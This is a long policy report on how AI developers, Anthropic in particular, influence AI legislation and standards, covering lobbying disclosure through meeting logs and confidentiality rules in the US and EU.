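In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had requested the legislative text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), adds that he did not consider it even a first draft of a bill. He said that if he had seriously been trying to pass a law, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text.

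According to both accounts, congressional offices asked for the wording. If they did, drafting it was the kind of free work that Hall and Deardorff describe. The episode is good evidence of access and of what Anthropic was willing to accept. It doesn't show influence, because no legislator is known to have copied a sentence of the draft into a bill.

The leak makes influence easier to detect because someone could now search later AI bills for phrases copied from the draft, as Carpenter and colleagues did with comments on financial rules. A match wouldn't prove much where Anthropic took its wording from California law. But the clause that would bar states from suspending a model is unusual enough that a close copy would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

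The leak also led Anthropic to change its request. Within days of publication, outsiders had identified a problem with the section on state laws and the company had agreed to fix it. The offices that received the draft privately may have noticed the problem too, but outsiders could not have done so until the draft became public.

### Too strict or too weak?

Amodei says he wants binding rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that he is again asking the federal government to apply his proposals to every frontier AI company, and is getting a chilly reception outside Anthropic. He also describes years of effort in the states. As 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic funded opponents of Leading the Future, a political group that resists AI regulation. Anthropic also promoted bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stricter than California's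 current law. Amodei believes it also played a key part in passing an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

Many online responses to his account were hostile. Some asked why the head of a private company should be designing laws. Others suspected that strict rules were a way to hold back open-source models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's paid products. Stigler made much the same complaint about older industries. Safety advocates, by contrast, think the leaked draft would restrain Anthropic too little.

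A single rule could protect the public very little and still reduce competition. For example, a law might require an expensive outside evaluation of each model but let developers pick a lenient evaluator. Large developers would rarely have to delay a release, while a small competitor might be unable to pay for the evaluation. Nothing in the leaked draft proves that Anthropic wanted this result.

Anthropic's record in the states counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted weak rules would have little reason to spend money promoting stricter ones. But the draft it circulated in Washington would have undone some of that work. Hashim lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws it would override. If SB 315 is the law that Amodei takes credit for, the draft would have cancelled one of his company's main successes. Cimino's explanation is that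 a federal law should replace state rules only if it is very strong, but the critics mainly argue that this draft was not strong enough.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California provides better evidence of influence, because the legislature published successive versions of its bills and one developer put its requests in writing. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down.

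Amodei recalls that every large AI company intensely disliked the bill. He thought Governor Gavin Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of those companies was neutral. By Amodei's account in 凤凰网, he personally wrote several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsor's team. He then worked with Anthropic's lawyers to turn one into a formal proposal, and wrote most of the letter asking the legislature for amendments.

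Anthropic made that letter public in July 2024, and Wiener amended the bill in August. At least two of the changes match its requests.

| Provision | Earlier version | What Anthropic asked for | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state regulator | A Frontier Model Division | Remove it | Removed, with some duties left to an existing agency |
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could sue over inadequate precautions | Narrow this power greatly | Civil penalties only after harm, or when there was an imminent threat |

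Wiener said at the time that the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The evidence includes a dated request, a matching change soon afterwards and an acknowledgement from the drafter. Few of the cases in Brussels or Washington have all three. But it doesn't isolate the effect of private access, because Anthropic sent a public letter while talking to Wiener's team, and other companies had complained about some of the same provisions.

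It is harder to decide whether the changes harmed the public. The earlier version would have let California penalise a developer for skipping a safety test before anything went wrong, while under the amended one the state would usually have had to wait for an injury or an imminent threat. That is a real loss of protection, but if Amodei was right about the politics, the alternative was no law, which might have been worse for the public.

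Amodei phoned Newsom to restate Anthropic's position, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Wiener had made concessions to a company that could improve the bill's chances but couldn't guarantee the governor's signature. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the industry shifted the text, but this did no direct harm because neither the original nor the amended bill became law.

### Sixty anonymous responses

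That same month, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on how California should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft in March 2025, with an online feedback form, and in final form in June. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 responses, so industry sent at least 15 and at most about half of the total.

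This was far more balanced than the meetings on the Volcker Rule or the EPA's early contacts with polluters. But the report summarises the responses without naming who sent them, because respondents had been promised privacy. Some respondents objected that AI companies are more cooperative about safety than the tobacco and fossil fuel companies the draft compared them to. Several comments urged California to avoid overregulation and to reward companies for competing on safety. AI developers may have written these comments, but academics hold such views too.

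The report explains how the group used the feedback and notes that the group's members disagreed with many of the criticisms. It also names 24 people who reviewed the draft, and lists none of them as affiliated with an AI developer. Outsiders can learn what changed and why, but usually not who asked for it. Some respondents published their own submissions, though companies with awkward requests have the least reason to publish theirs. Respondents may have answered more frankly because they were promised privacy, but the group could have kept names private and still stated whether each criticism came mainly from companies, universities or civil society.

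Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of serious incidents. They did not endorse any bill. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, includes all three measures for the largest developers, but not SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

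SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. An expert report followed the veto, and Wiener had good reason to write a bill that Newsom would sign. The industry's resistance may have contributed to the veto, and so indirectly to the narrower law, but that link is much weaker than the one between Anthropic's letter and the August amendments.

Outside evaluation is a better place to look for developers' influence on SB 53. The expert report calls it one of the key ways to make AI more transparent. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The change moved the bill away from the experts' advice and lightened developers' duties. To show that developers caused it, a researcher would need their letters from the summer of 2025 and some sign that the drafters acted on them. The report gives an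 innocent explanation, since some respondents had warned that there were few established evaluators and no agreed standards for their work.

State wording can also spread to federal proposals. The thresholds in Anthropic's federal draft, more than 50 people or $1 billion, came from California law. Mowshowitz describes such thresholds as a compromise between people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher. A company that wins a higher threshold in one state can later present it to Congress as the existing standard, even if the original reasons for it no longer apply.

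### Developers as authors

Developers could avoid having to persuade officials by writing the standards themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The talks began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. So far the companies have only talked to each other, and there is no draft text to assess.

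A private standard would not bind anyone at first. It could become important if Congress passed something like Anthropic's leaked draft, which requires outside evaluations but gives the Commerce Department no power to define a good one. Evaluators would need a standard, and the developers' body might have the only one available.

This could help with the problem Bullock identified. If every evaluator had to run the same demanding tests, developers would gain less by shopping around for a lenient one. But the three companies could also choose tests that their own models already pass. Suppose they agree on a cyberattack test that takes 200 engineers to run. They already have the staff, but a smaller developer that was not part of the talks would have to hire those engineers or pay a competitor to run the test.

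## Do meeting logs and equal-access rules work?

Outsiders learned about the congressional aides' trip to Austin from a news report, and about Anthropic's draft bill from a leak. Meeting logs would make such discoveries routine. A log is a published record of who met whom about a rule, when, and on what subject. The European Commission and several US agencies have published them. The logs make unequal access easy to measure, but access has stayed unequal, and many entries give too little detail for a critic to respond to what was said.

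### What a log is for

| Purpose | What each entry needs | When it must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Let others rebut a developer's claims | The claims, the evidence and the wording the developer asked for | Before the drafter decides, with time to reply |
| Let courts and researchers trace influence | The date, the clause, any documents, and names in a standard form | For a court, before it reviews the rule; for researchers, at any time |
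| Deter improper contact | The names of everyone present | On a predictable date, with someone checking for missing entries |

A log can serve one of these purposes well and fail at the others. Full minutes published a year after a rule takes effect help historians but come too late for critics to reply. A list of names might deter an official from meeting a developer that has just offered her a job, but a university laboratory can't learn from it which claim to check. Researchers also need drafts from before and after the meeting, like those Haeder and Yackee had for OIRA.

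### The same meeting, recorded twice

Suppose an agency is drafting a rule that would make developers test whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. Its staff meet with Larkfield, an invented developer.

| Field | Bare entry | Entry that a critic could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 4 | March 4, by video call |
| People | Larkfield | Larkfield's policy director and head of testing; two agency engineers |
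| Subject | AI safety testing | Draft clause 12, a cyberattack test before release |
| Claim | | The test takes 14 weeks and costs $6 million per model |
| Evidence | | A six-page summary of two trial runs, attached; Larkfield kept the raw results |
| Request | | Replace "before release" with "within 90 days after release" |
| What officials told Larkfield | | Clause 12 is still open |
| Next step | | Staff will settle the clause after April 10 and will read replies until then |

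A university team that has run the same test can do nothing with the bare entry. The full entry gives that team and a security group enough to respond without Larkfield's raw results. The university team can reply that its own run took five weeks because it tested many tasks at once, and ask whether Larkfield ran them one by one. The security group can point out that the new wording would leave a dangerous model on sale for up to three months before anyone tested it.

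The entry also records what Larkfield learned. A visitor who learns that a clause is still open knows where to focus its lobbying, and its critics won't know this unless someone writes it down. ACUS suggests that agencies consider giving staff guidance on how much to tell visitors.

### How four real logs compare

| | OIRA | FCC | Agencies writing Dodd-Frank rules | European Commission, since January 2025 |
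|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose meetings | OIRA staff, about a rule under review | Commissioners and staff, about a proposed rule | Officials at agencies that chose to keep a log | Commissioners, their personal staff, and managers down to head of unit |
| How soon | Bookings appear in advance; visitors can add names and papers until 24 hours afterwards | Normally within two business days | Each agency decided | Within two weeks |
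| Substance | Subject only | Summary of arguments and data | Varied by agency | Main points and positions |
| Documents | Yes | Yes | Varied by agency | Not required |
| Early drafting | Only once the agency sends OIRA a draft | Generally not | Yes | Yes |

Under section 1.1206 of the FCC's rules, a company that discusses a proposed rule with staff must file a record that lists everyone present and summarises what the company argued. Its critics can normally read the record within two business days of the meeting. But because the company writes the summary itself, it might describe a threat to sue as a legal concern.

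The public learns more from OIRA's meeting log when visitors share written materials. OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* explains that the office publishes attendees' names, their organisations and any materials they share, which can include suggested wording. Officials are in "listening mode" and don't share or discuss the draft, so a developer should learn little about it that its critics don't know. According to OIRA's *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023), the public can also see who has booked a meeting. A safety group that sees a developer's booking can request its own meeting, though OIRA cancels any that remain when it finishes its review. The executive order behind the log creates no legally enforceable right, so a critic couldn't sue over a missing entry.

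The Dodd-Frank logs covered the months before a proposal, so Krawiec could count banks' meetings on the Volcker Rule. The SEC's newer log, *Crypto Task Force Meetings*, is also fairly informative because it links each meeting to its agenda and the participants' papers. But it lists only meetings that people requested through an online form, so a phone call from an official would presumably not appear.

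On paper, the European Commission has the strongest system of the four. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* applies to commissioners and their personal staff, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* applies to managers. Both require minutes that include the "main points raised and positions expressed", at any stage of policymaking. They took effect halfway through the drafting of the Code of Practice. But they don't cover staff below head of unit or outside experts such as the Code's chairs, so nobody at the Commission had to record a meeting between a developer and the chairs alone.

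### What the Commission's log contains

Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 27,523 logged meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. Much of the rise must come from the new duty on managers, since the rules now cover more than 1,400 officials.

Outsiders can use the log to see how often a subject comes up. MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025) reports that AI featured in 58 of 146 logged meetings with the five largest technology companies in the first half of 2025, when drafters wrote the Code's third draft and most of its final text. A critic would need minutes detailed enough to show whether anyone raised external evaluation or copyright.

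Some minutes are nearly empty. Hoedeman (2025), in *Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, asked the Commission for fuller notes of four meetings because the published minutes were only 21 to 39 words long. Four months later he was still waiting for a substantive answer. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* (2025) relays an investigation by the news site Follow the Money, which found that the Commission published bland summaries of meetings with prominent lobbyists but kept fuller minutes confidential, releasing them only on request and with heavy redactions. These examples show that a duty to record "positions expressed" leaves officials a lot of discretion, but we can't infer how common the problem is from cases picked by campaigners and journalists.

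Published minutes also leave out the names of the people who spoke for each organisation. The Ombudsman suggested asking lobbyists if they would agree to be named, but the European Commission replied that this was incompatible with its rules because the views belong to the organisation. If a developer sent a former Commission official to meet her former colleagues, the minutes would show only the developer's name.

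Other meetings are never logged. Euronews (2026) found internal documents about a call in March 2025 between senior Commission officials, gas companies and the US Chamber of Commerce on methane rules. The call was missing from the transparency register, although registered lobbyists took part. The Commission did not comment.

In an earlier complaint, a journalist said that the Commission had kept no minutes of 15 high-level meetings. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s record keeping in relation to meetings*, two of the meetings had never happened and six had minutes. For the other seven, the Commission said that papers prepared beforehand, or the visitors' own documents, recorded the content well enough. The Ombudsman accepted this in November 2024, before the current rules applied. But a briefing written before a meeting can't record what the visitor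 asks for during it.

### Has publication evened out access?

500 organisations account for 47% of the meetings that Kergueno counted. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) make up 27% of registered lobbyists but took part in only 16% of the meetings, a share that has not changed since the new rules began. Publicity alone has evidently not led officials to meet a wider range of people.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison covers commissioners' personal staff. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports that NGOs' share of meetings with these staff fell from 22% in the previous term to 16%. The log is unlikely to have caused the drop, because these officials already had to publish their meetings and the Commission's priorities moved from environmental policy towards competitiveness over the same period.

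Krawiec, Libgober, and Haeder and Yackee all used logs to study lobbying, but none of them tested whether keeping a log changed what officials wrote, and the EU figures only count meetings. The claim that logs improve rules therefore rests on argument rather than evidence. Researchers could test it using the EU's extension of meeting disclosure to managers. They could measure how far drafts moved towards lobbyists' requests before and after January 2025, then compare the change in departments where managers held most of the meetings with the change in departments where commissioners' staff, whose meetings were already public, held most of them.

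### Contacts that stay out of the log

For AI, the most important gap in the EU rules is an exemption for meetings that answer a "direct and specific" request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. If an official asks Larkfield how long a cyberattack test takes, the meeting may not need a log entry. Yet these are the meetings where a developer's private knowledge matters most and a false answer does the most harm.

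The Commission uses the exemption for "reality checks", a new type of consultation in which it asks people it has selected, mainly from companies, about their difficulties with EU rules. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry after a civil society organisation complained (*How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*, 2026). The complaint alleges one-sided results in several areas, including the Digital Omnibus, the package that would loosen the AI Act and other digital laws. Anjinho asked how the Commission tells a request for facts from a discussion of policy. The Commission's defence is that these meetings only gather information (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry into transparency of Commission's 'reality checks' with stakeholders*). In practice, facts and policy are hard to separate, because an engineer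 who explains that a test takes 14 weeks will probably add that a ten-week deadline is too short.

Lobbyists can also work through third parties. The EU rules exempt meetings with national governments and most meetings with foreign ones. If Germany's economy ministry had passed on Google's and Microsoft's objections to the Code, the log would not have shown it. A developer could also fund a friendly campaign group. The European Court of Auditors, reviewing 2019 to 2022, found that 1,207 of 3,529 registered NGOs and similar bodies did not have to disclose who funded them, because they had declared that they spoke only for themselves or their members. The auditors treated this as a risk but did not accuse the groups of hiding anything.

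The rules that the auditors examined did not cover unplanned phone calls and emails, and the current rules still exempt spontaneous meetings. In Washington, according to POGO, OIRA must disclose only meetings in which the parties explicitly discuss a particular rule. A developer's meeting about AI regulation in general might therefore go undisclosed.

Enforcement is weak as well. The auditors found few internal checks on whether EU officials followed the rules on meetings. Lobbyists who break the register's code of conduct mainly risk removal from the register, and complaints and investigations led to only six removals in four years. Germany can fine lobbyists up to €50,000 for deliberate breaches of its own register's rules. The EU log depends on officials to report their own meetings, and the Commission's 2024 decisions set no penalty for omitting one, so it does little to deter the few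 officials who have something to hide.

These gaps don't prove that logs push conversations into hidden channels. Lobbyists phoned officials long before anyone kept a log, and nobody has counted the calls before and after logging began.

### Would people stop talking?

Critics of logs argue that people speak less freely on the record. *Making sense of the new Commission's Working Methods* (2024), from the consultancy DGA Group, predicted that compulsory minutes could discourage officials from accepting meetings and lead them to gather information at events instead. The number of logged meetings has since risen sharply, but many of the officials concerned had never had to log a meeting before, so the rise doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Officials may also keep minutes short so that visitors will go on talking to them.

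Experience at the Surface Transportation Board suggests that regulators can disclose meetings and still have useful conversations. The Board published summaries of its meetings with companies and their customers, who still answered its questions about whether its proposals were workable, and many hoped for more meetings. But AI developers may have stronger reasons to keep quiet, because a weakness in an unreleased model is much more sensitive than railroad performance data.

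Another objection is that logs burden small groups. Under the FCC's system, a charity with two staff members has the same two days to summarise a meeting as a company with a legal department. ACUS's advice allows agency staff to write the summary instead, and an agency could offer that to small groups. In Brussels, a group must register before a manager may meet it.

Searchable entries would save small groups reading time, but only if officials fill them in consistently. Kergueno found that members of the European Parliament enter the same organisation under different names, so nobody can reliably match the meetings with the register.

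### Changing who gets heard

Even a perfect log only records who got in. Other remedies change who gets in, or reduce the drafter's dependence on those who do.

| Remedy | How private influence works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open meetings | Only the developer has the facts | It may withhold secrets |
| Reply comments | Nobody answers the developer's facts or its warnings about opposition | They come after the proposal |
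| Equal workshops | Drafters absorb one side's outlook | Some groups can't spare an expert |
| Funded public advocates | Developers supply free work, or more information than critics can read | Someone must decide what the public wants |
| In-house technical staff | Drafters need developers' facts and free work | Staff may share the industry's outlook |

OIRA's open-door policy shows that an equal right to a meeting can achieve little. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* cites the group's own 2011 count, in which industry supplied 65% of participants and public-interest groups 12%. In its 2023 guidance, OIRA promised to put newcomers first when requests exceeded the time available, but most rules drew fewer than five requests, so this priority rarely mattered. The training and plain-language instructions that OIRA also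 promised are more likely to help.

An open meeting would let another engineer challenge Larkfield's figure of 14 weeks on the spot. It would do less to change who attends, since the technology industry has dominated Senate hearings on AI even though they were public.

Reply comments give people a second round to answer what others wrote in the first. ACUS recommends considering them when many people ask for private meetings after the deadline for comments. The Surface Transportation Board used a second round when it rewrote its own rules on private contacts, and received nine opening comments and three replies. In one reply, the railroads' association said it did not oppose a definition proposed by coal shippers. The Board kept its own wording, but it had learned that two groups that often oppose each other could both accept the shippers' definition. A reply round can also test a warning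 that "the industry" will fight a clause, because individual companies can say whether they agree.

Workshops give equal access only if they happen at the same stage, with the same draft and the same minutes. Civil society's workshop on the Code reportedly came too late for anything but minor changes. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski want agencies to identify missing groups and invite them in before publishing a proposal. Equal time for everyone is impractical because an hour with each of the Code's nearly 400 participating organisations would take about ten 40-hour weeks per draft. Groups with similar views would have to share a slot.

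Even then, few small groups could keep up. A government could pay an advocate to read every submission, commission tests and draft amendments, which would give drafters a second source of free work. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski include public-interest representation among their proposals. For AI, it would be hard to decide what the advocate should argue, because someone who wanted strict testing and someone who wanted to protect small open-source developers might both claim to speak for the public.

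An agency with its own engineers has less need to take a developer's word. If the engineers catch 70% of the developer's false claims, the drafter is as well off as if outsiders had rebutted 70% in public, and the developer's secrets stay inside the agency. The engineers would need access to the model, or at least the power to demand test results. If the agency hired all of them from developers, it might adopt the industry's assumptions.

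With these remedies in place, a developer can still refuse to sign a voluntary code, and only a credible threat of binding rules would weaken that power.

### Software that reads the submissions

Neither officials nor small groups have time to read everything in a long docket. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built software to help with this and tried it on 4,322 responses to a consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. The software splits long documents into paragraphs and gives each one to a language model, which lists the topics it finds and must copy out a passage to support each topic. A user can then pick a topic, see how many business associations or NGOs raised it, and read their exact words.

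The model produced 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% of them matched the source text. It also found concerns outside the seven topics the researchers had given it, such as age verification. The match rate shows that nearly all the quotations are real, but not that the topics are right or that the model found all of them. Bertaglia and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work.

The software has another weakness that matters more for tracing influence. Before the model processes a document, a filter removes paragraphs that look like clutter, and it works less well on tables and itemised recommendations. Lobbyists often put their requested changes in those forms, so the filter could discard the proposed wording and keep the general introduction.

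*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) comes closer than the software does to comparing submissions with changes to a legal text. It describes a tool that looks for similar passages in documents by lobby groups and by members of the Parliament. According to the paper, a match might result from influence, but someone has to read both texts and consider the context before claiming that it does.

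A full log would make such tools more useful. If the entry for March 4 contained Larkfield's proposed wording, software could search every later draft of clause 12 for that wording and flag the first draft that contained it. The software couldn't do this if the entry contained only a 25-word summary of "AI safety testing".

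## What should developers be allowed to keep confidential?

A log entry detailed enough for critics to answer may also contain information that a developer has good reason to hide. When the invented developer Larkfield told an agency that a cyberattack test takes 14 weeks, it kept the raw results of its trial runs. Those results might show attackers where the model is weak, but they might also show that Larkfield could have finished in five weeks. If the agency treats the whole file as confidential, it hides any evidence against the 14-week claim along with the security details.

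### Five kinds of information

| What the developer shares | Best reason for secrecy | Who loses if outsiders can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Security details, such as a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them at once | Customers, and other developers whose models have the same flaw |
| Dangerous-capability findings, such as how far a model helps a novice make a pathogen | They show criminals which model to misuse, and for what | Health and security agencies that could prepare, and anyone who would want a stricter rule |
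| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals could copy work they didn't pay for | Authors whose work is in the training data, and researchers checking safety claims |
| Cost estimates | They reveal staffing and suppliers' prices, and rivals who know each other's costs can collude more easily | The people a rule would protect, if the estimate is too high |
| Policy arguments | People speak more frankly in private, and may fear retaliation from a government | Everyone who would have argued the other side |

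Developers have the strongest case for confidentiality when they are protecting the details of a security flaw, but usually only until they fix it. For findings about a model's capabilities, drafters should publish the conclusions but not the dangerous details. For example, they can report that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen without describing the steps it helped with. Even that conclusion might attract a few criminals, but the public can't judge a safety rule without knowing what danger it addresses.

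Confidentiality causes more conflict over developers' cost estimates than over their trade secrets. An official writing a testing rule seldom needs to know how a developer trained its model. But drafters rely heavily on cost estimates, and a developer that dislikes a rule gains from exaggerating them.

Policy arguments have the weakest claim to confidentiality. A developer's lobbyist might admit in private that her company could accept a stricter test than its trade association will, and an official would want to know that. But Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly described the reverse, with companies supporting regulation in public and resisting it in private.

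### US law after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse requests for trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". From 1974, courts generally asked whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The department refused, lost at trial and didn't appeal, so a supermarket trade association took over the case. The Court ruled for the association by six votes to three, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government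 has assured the owner of privacy. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

A developer can pass this test easily. Larkfield doesn't publish its testing costs, so if an official promises to keep them private, they probably count as confidential. Exemption 4 has no public-interest override, so a requester can't win by showing that the estimate affects millions of people. The one remaining check is a 2016 law that lets agencies withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

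Agencies have some control because they can choose what information to give an assurance of confidentiality for. An agency could announce that it will keep vulnerabilities private but publish cost estimates, so that no developer submits an estimate expecting secrecy. A court might not uphold this approach, because the Supreme Court left open whether information can be confidential without an assurance. ACUS recommends that each agency's policy on private contacts explain how it will treat sensitive information. It also notes that officials in some fields, such as tax, face severe penalties for disclosure, which gives a cautious official a strong reason to withhold information when the policy is vague.

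### The European rules

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents held by the European Commission, Parliament and Council. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, whatever the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". An institution could therefore keep a working method for attacking a model secret on public security grounds, but before withholding a cost estimate it would have to weigh the commercial harm against the public interest in disclosure, a step US law doesn't require.

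Article 78 of the AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality. The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as public and national security. Authorities may request only data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. The article doesn't repeal the right of access, so officials have to apply both laws to the same document. Two recent disputes, neither about a general-purpose AI model, suggest how the Commission might apply both.

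### Who is writing the AI standards?

The first dispute concerns the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21. Both sell their standards and claim copyright in them, and for years the Commission refused to give the public free copies.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It reasoned that a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legislation behind it, so the standard has legal effects and is part of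 EU law. People must be able to read the law to know their rights and duties, so the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The judgment covered finished standards, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know who was writing the unfinished ones. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the Ombudsman in July, and in August the Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and had no record of the affiliations. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on September 26, 2025, and pointed out in the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, after engineers measure how much more often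 a hiring program wrongly rejects women than men, someone still has to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate.

The European Commission described the extent of this secrecy in its reply of February 2026. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. Under their code of conduct, experts who use information from outside the official minutes are not to reveal who else attended or whom those people work for. Even on the committee's internal platform, an expert's entry gives only the national standards body that appointed her. If Larkfield sent an engineer through the German standards body, the Commission's observers couldn't learn from the platform that she worked for Larkfield.

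The Commission argued that the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts. A harmonised standard has legal effects only once the EU's Official Journal cites it, and the journal had not yet cited any for the AI Act. That is a reasonable reading of the judgment. But the Commission also said it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. A company might use a draft standard instead of buying the final one, so that argument is more convincing for drafts than for a list of experts' employers, which nobody would buy. The Commission had also cited data protection, but it could publish the employers without naming the experts.

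Corporate Europe Observatory also said that a few large companies dominated the work, but the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on the closed platform. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with clients in the industry, so Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. Other evidence supports the Commission. An association for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management, and the EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission conceded that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

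The European Ombudsman wrote a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, on April 30, 2026. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had explained how it monitors the committee, and asked what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman also noted that the Court of Justice had taken no position on whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing minutes and lists of participants.

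The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more transparent and made several suggestions, which the Ombudsman publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

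The finding about review has some support. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all the draft standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also ruled that an existing international standard on AI management didn't satisfy the Act. But such a review can only catch a clause that falls short of the law. If two versions of a clause would both satisfy the Act, and a company's engineer persuaded the committee to choose the one her employer already meets, the reviewers would have no reason to object and couldn't know that she had influenced the choice.

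CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help more people take part in the committee's work. Outsiders can comment on a standard during a public enquiry, but only after the committee has drafted it.

### X's risk report

The second dispute is about enforcing a law rather than writing one, but the Commission defended secrecy with arguments that developers could also use. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess each year the risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. They must send the Commission a report and publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit, though they may redact confidential information.

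The Commission received the first report from X, formerly Twitter, on September 14, 2023. A journalist asked for it 12 days later. In November, the Commission refused to release it, in order to protect X's commercial interests. In December, it opened an investigation into X, partly because of the report. It refused again in June 2024, this time without assessing the report's contents. It relied on a general presumption that disclosure would harm both X and the investigation.

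EU courts allow some files to be presumed confidential, including those on mergers and state aid. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that the laws behind those files give outsiders no right to see them. The DSA, by contrast, requires platforms to publish their risk reports even during an investigation. X published a redacted version of its report on November 27, 2024, the last day allowed and 14 months after a journalist requested the report. The journalist said key parts were missing.

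In November 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission read the report and release as much as possible, including passages X had redacted. The Commission refused. It argued that if it consulted X and got no answer, it would have to decide which details were sensitive, and X might sue. It also called the interest in checking whether platforms obey the law a private one. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) rejected both points in May and confirmed a finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman noted that, by the Commission's reasoning, no institution could ever release a document written by an outsider, since any outsider might fail to reply. But the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to release anything, and the case closed with X's redactions still in place.

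The Commission also warned that disclosure would damage the trust its dialogue with platforms depends on. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely, because platforms must supply the information by law and face fines if they don't. That reasoning is weaker for rule drafting, where developers often share what they know voluntarily and can stop doing so. The AI Act also doesn't require developers to publish their full risk assessments, so the Ombudsman's best argument against a general presumption might not apply to them.

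A proposed EU law against child sexual abuse offers a closer parallel to rule drafting. While preparing it, the Commission met Thorn, an organisation that sells software for detecting abuse images, and later refused a journalist full access to four related documents. *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation*, published by IOI, an international association of ombudsmen, reports that the Ombudsman recommended disclosing them so that the public could see how outsiders' input had informed the proposal. The Commission again declined to follow the recommendation.

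### Limits on secrecy, and their costs

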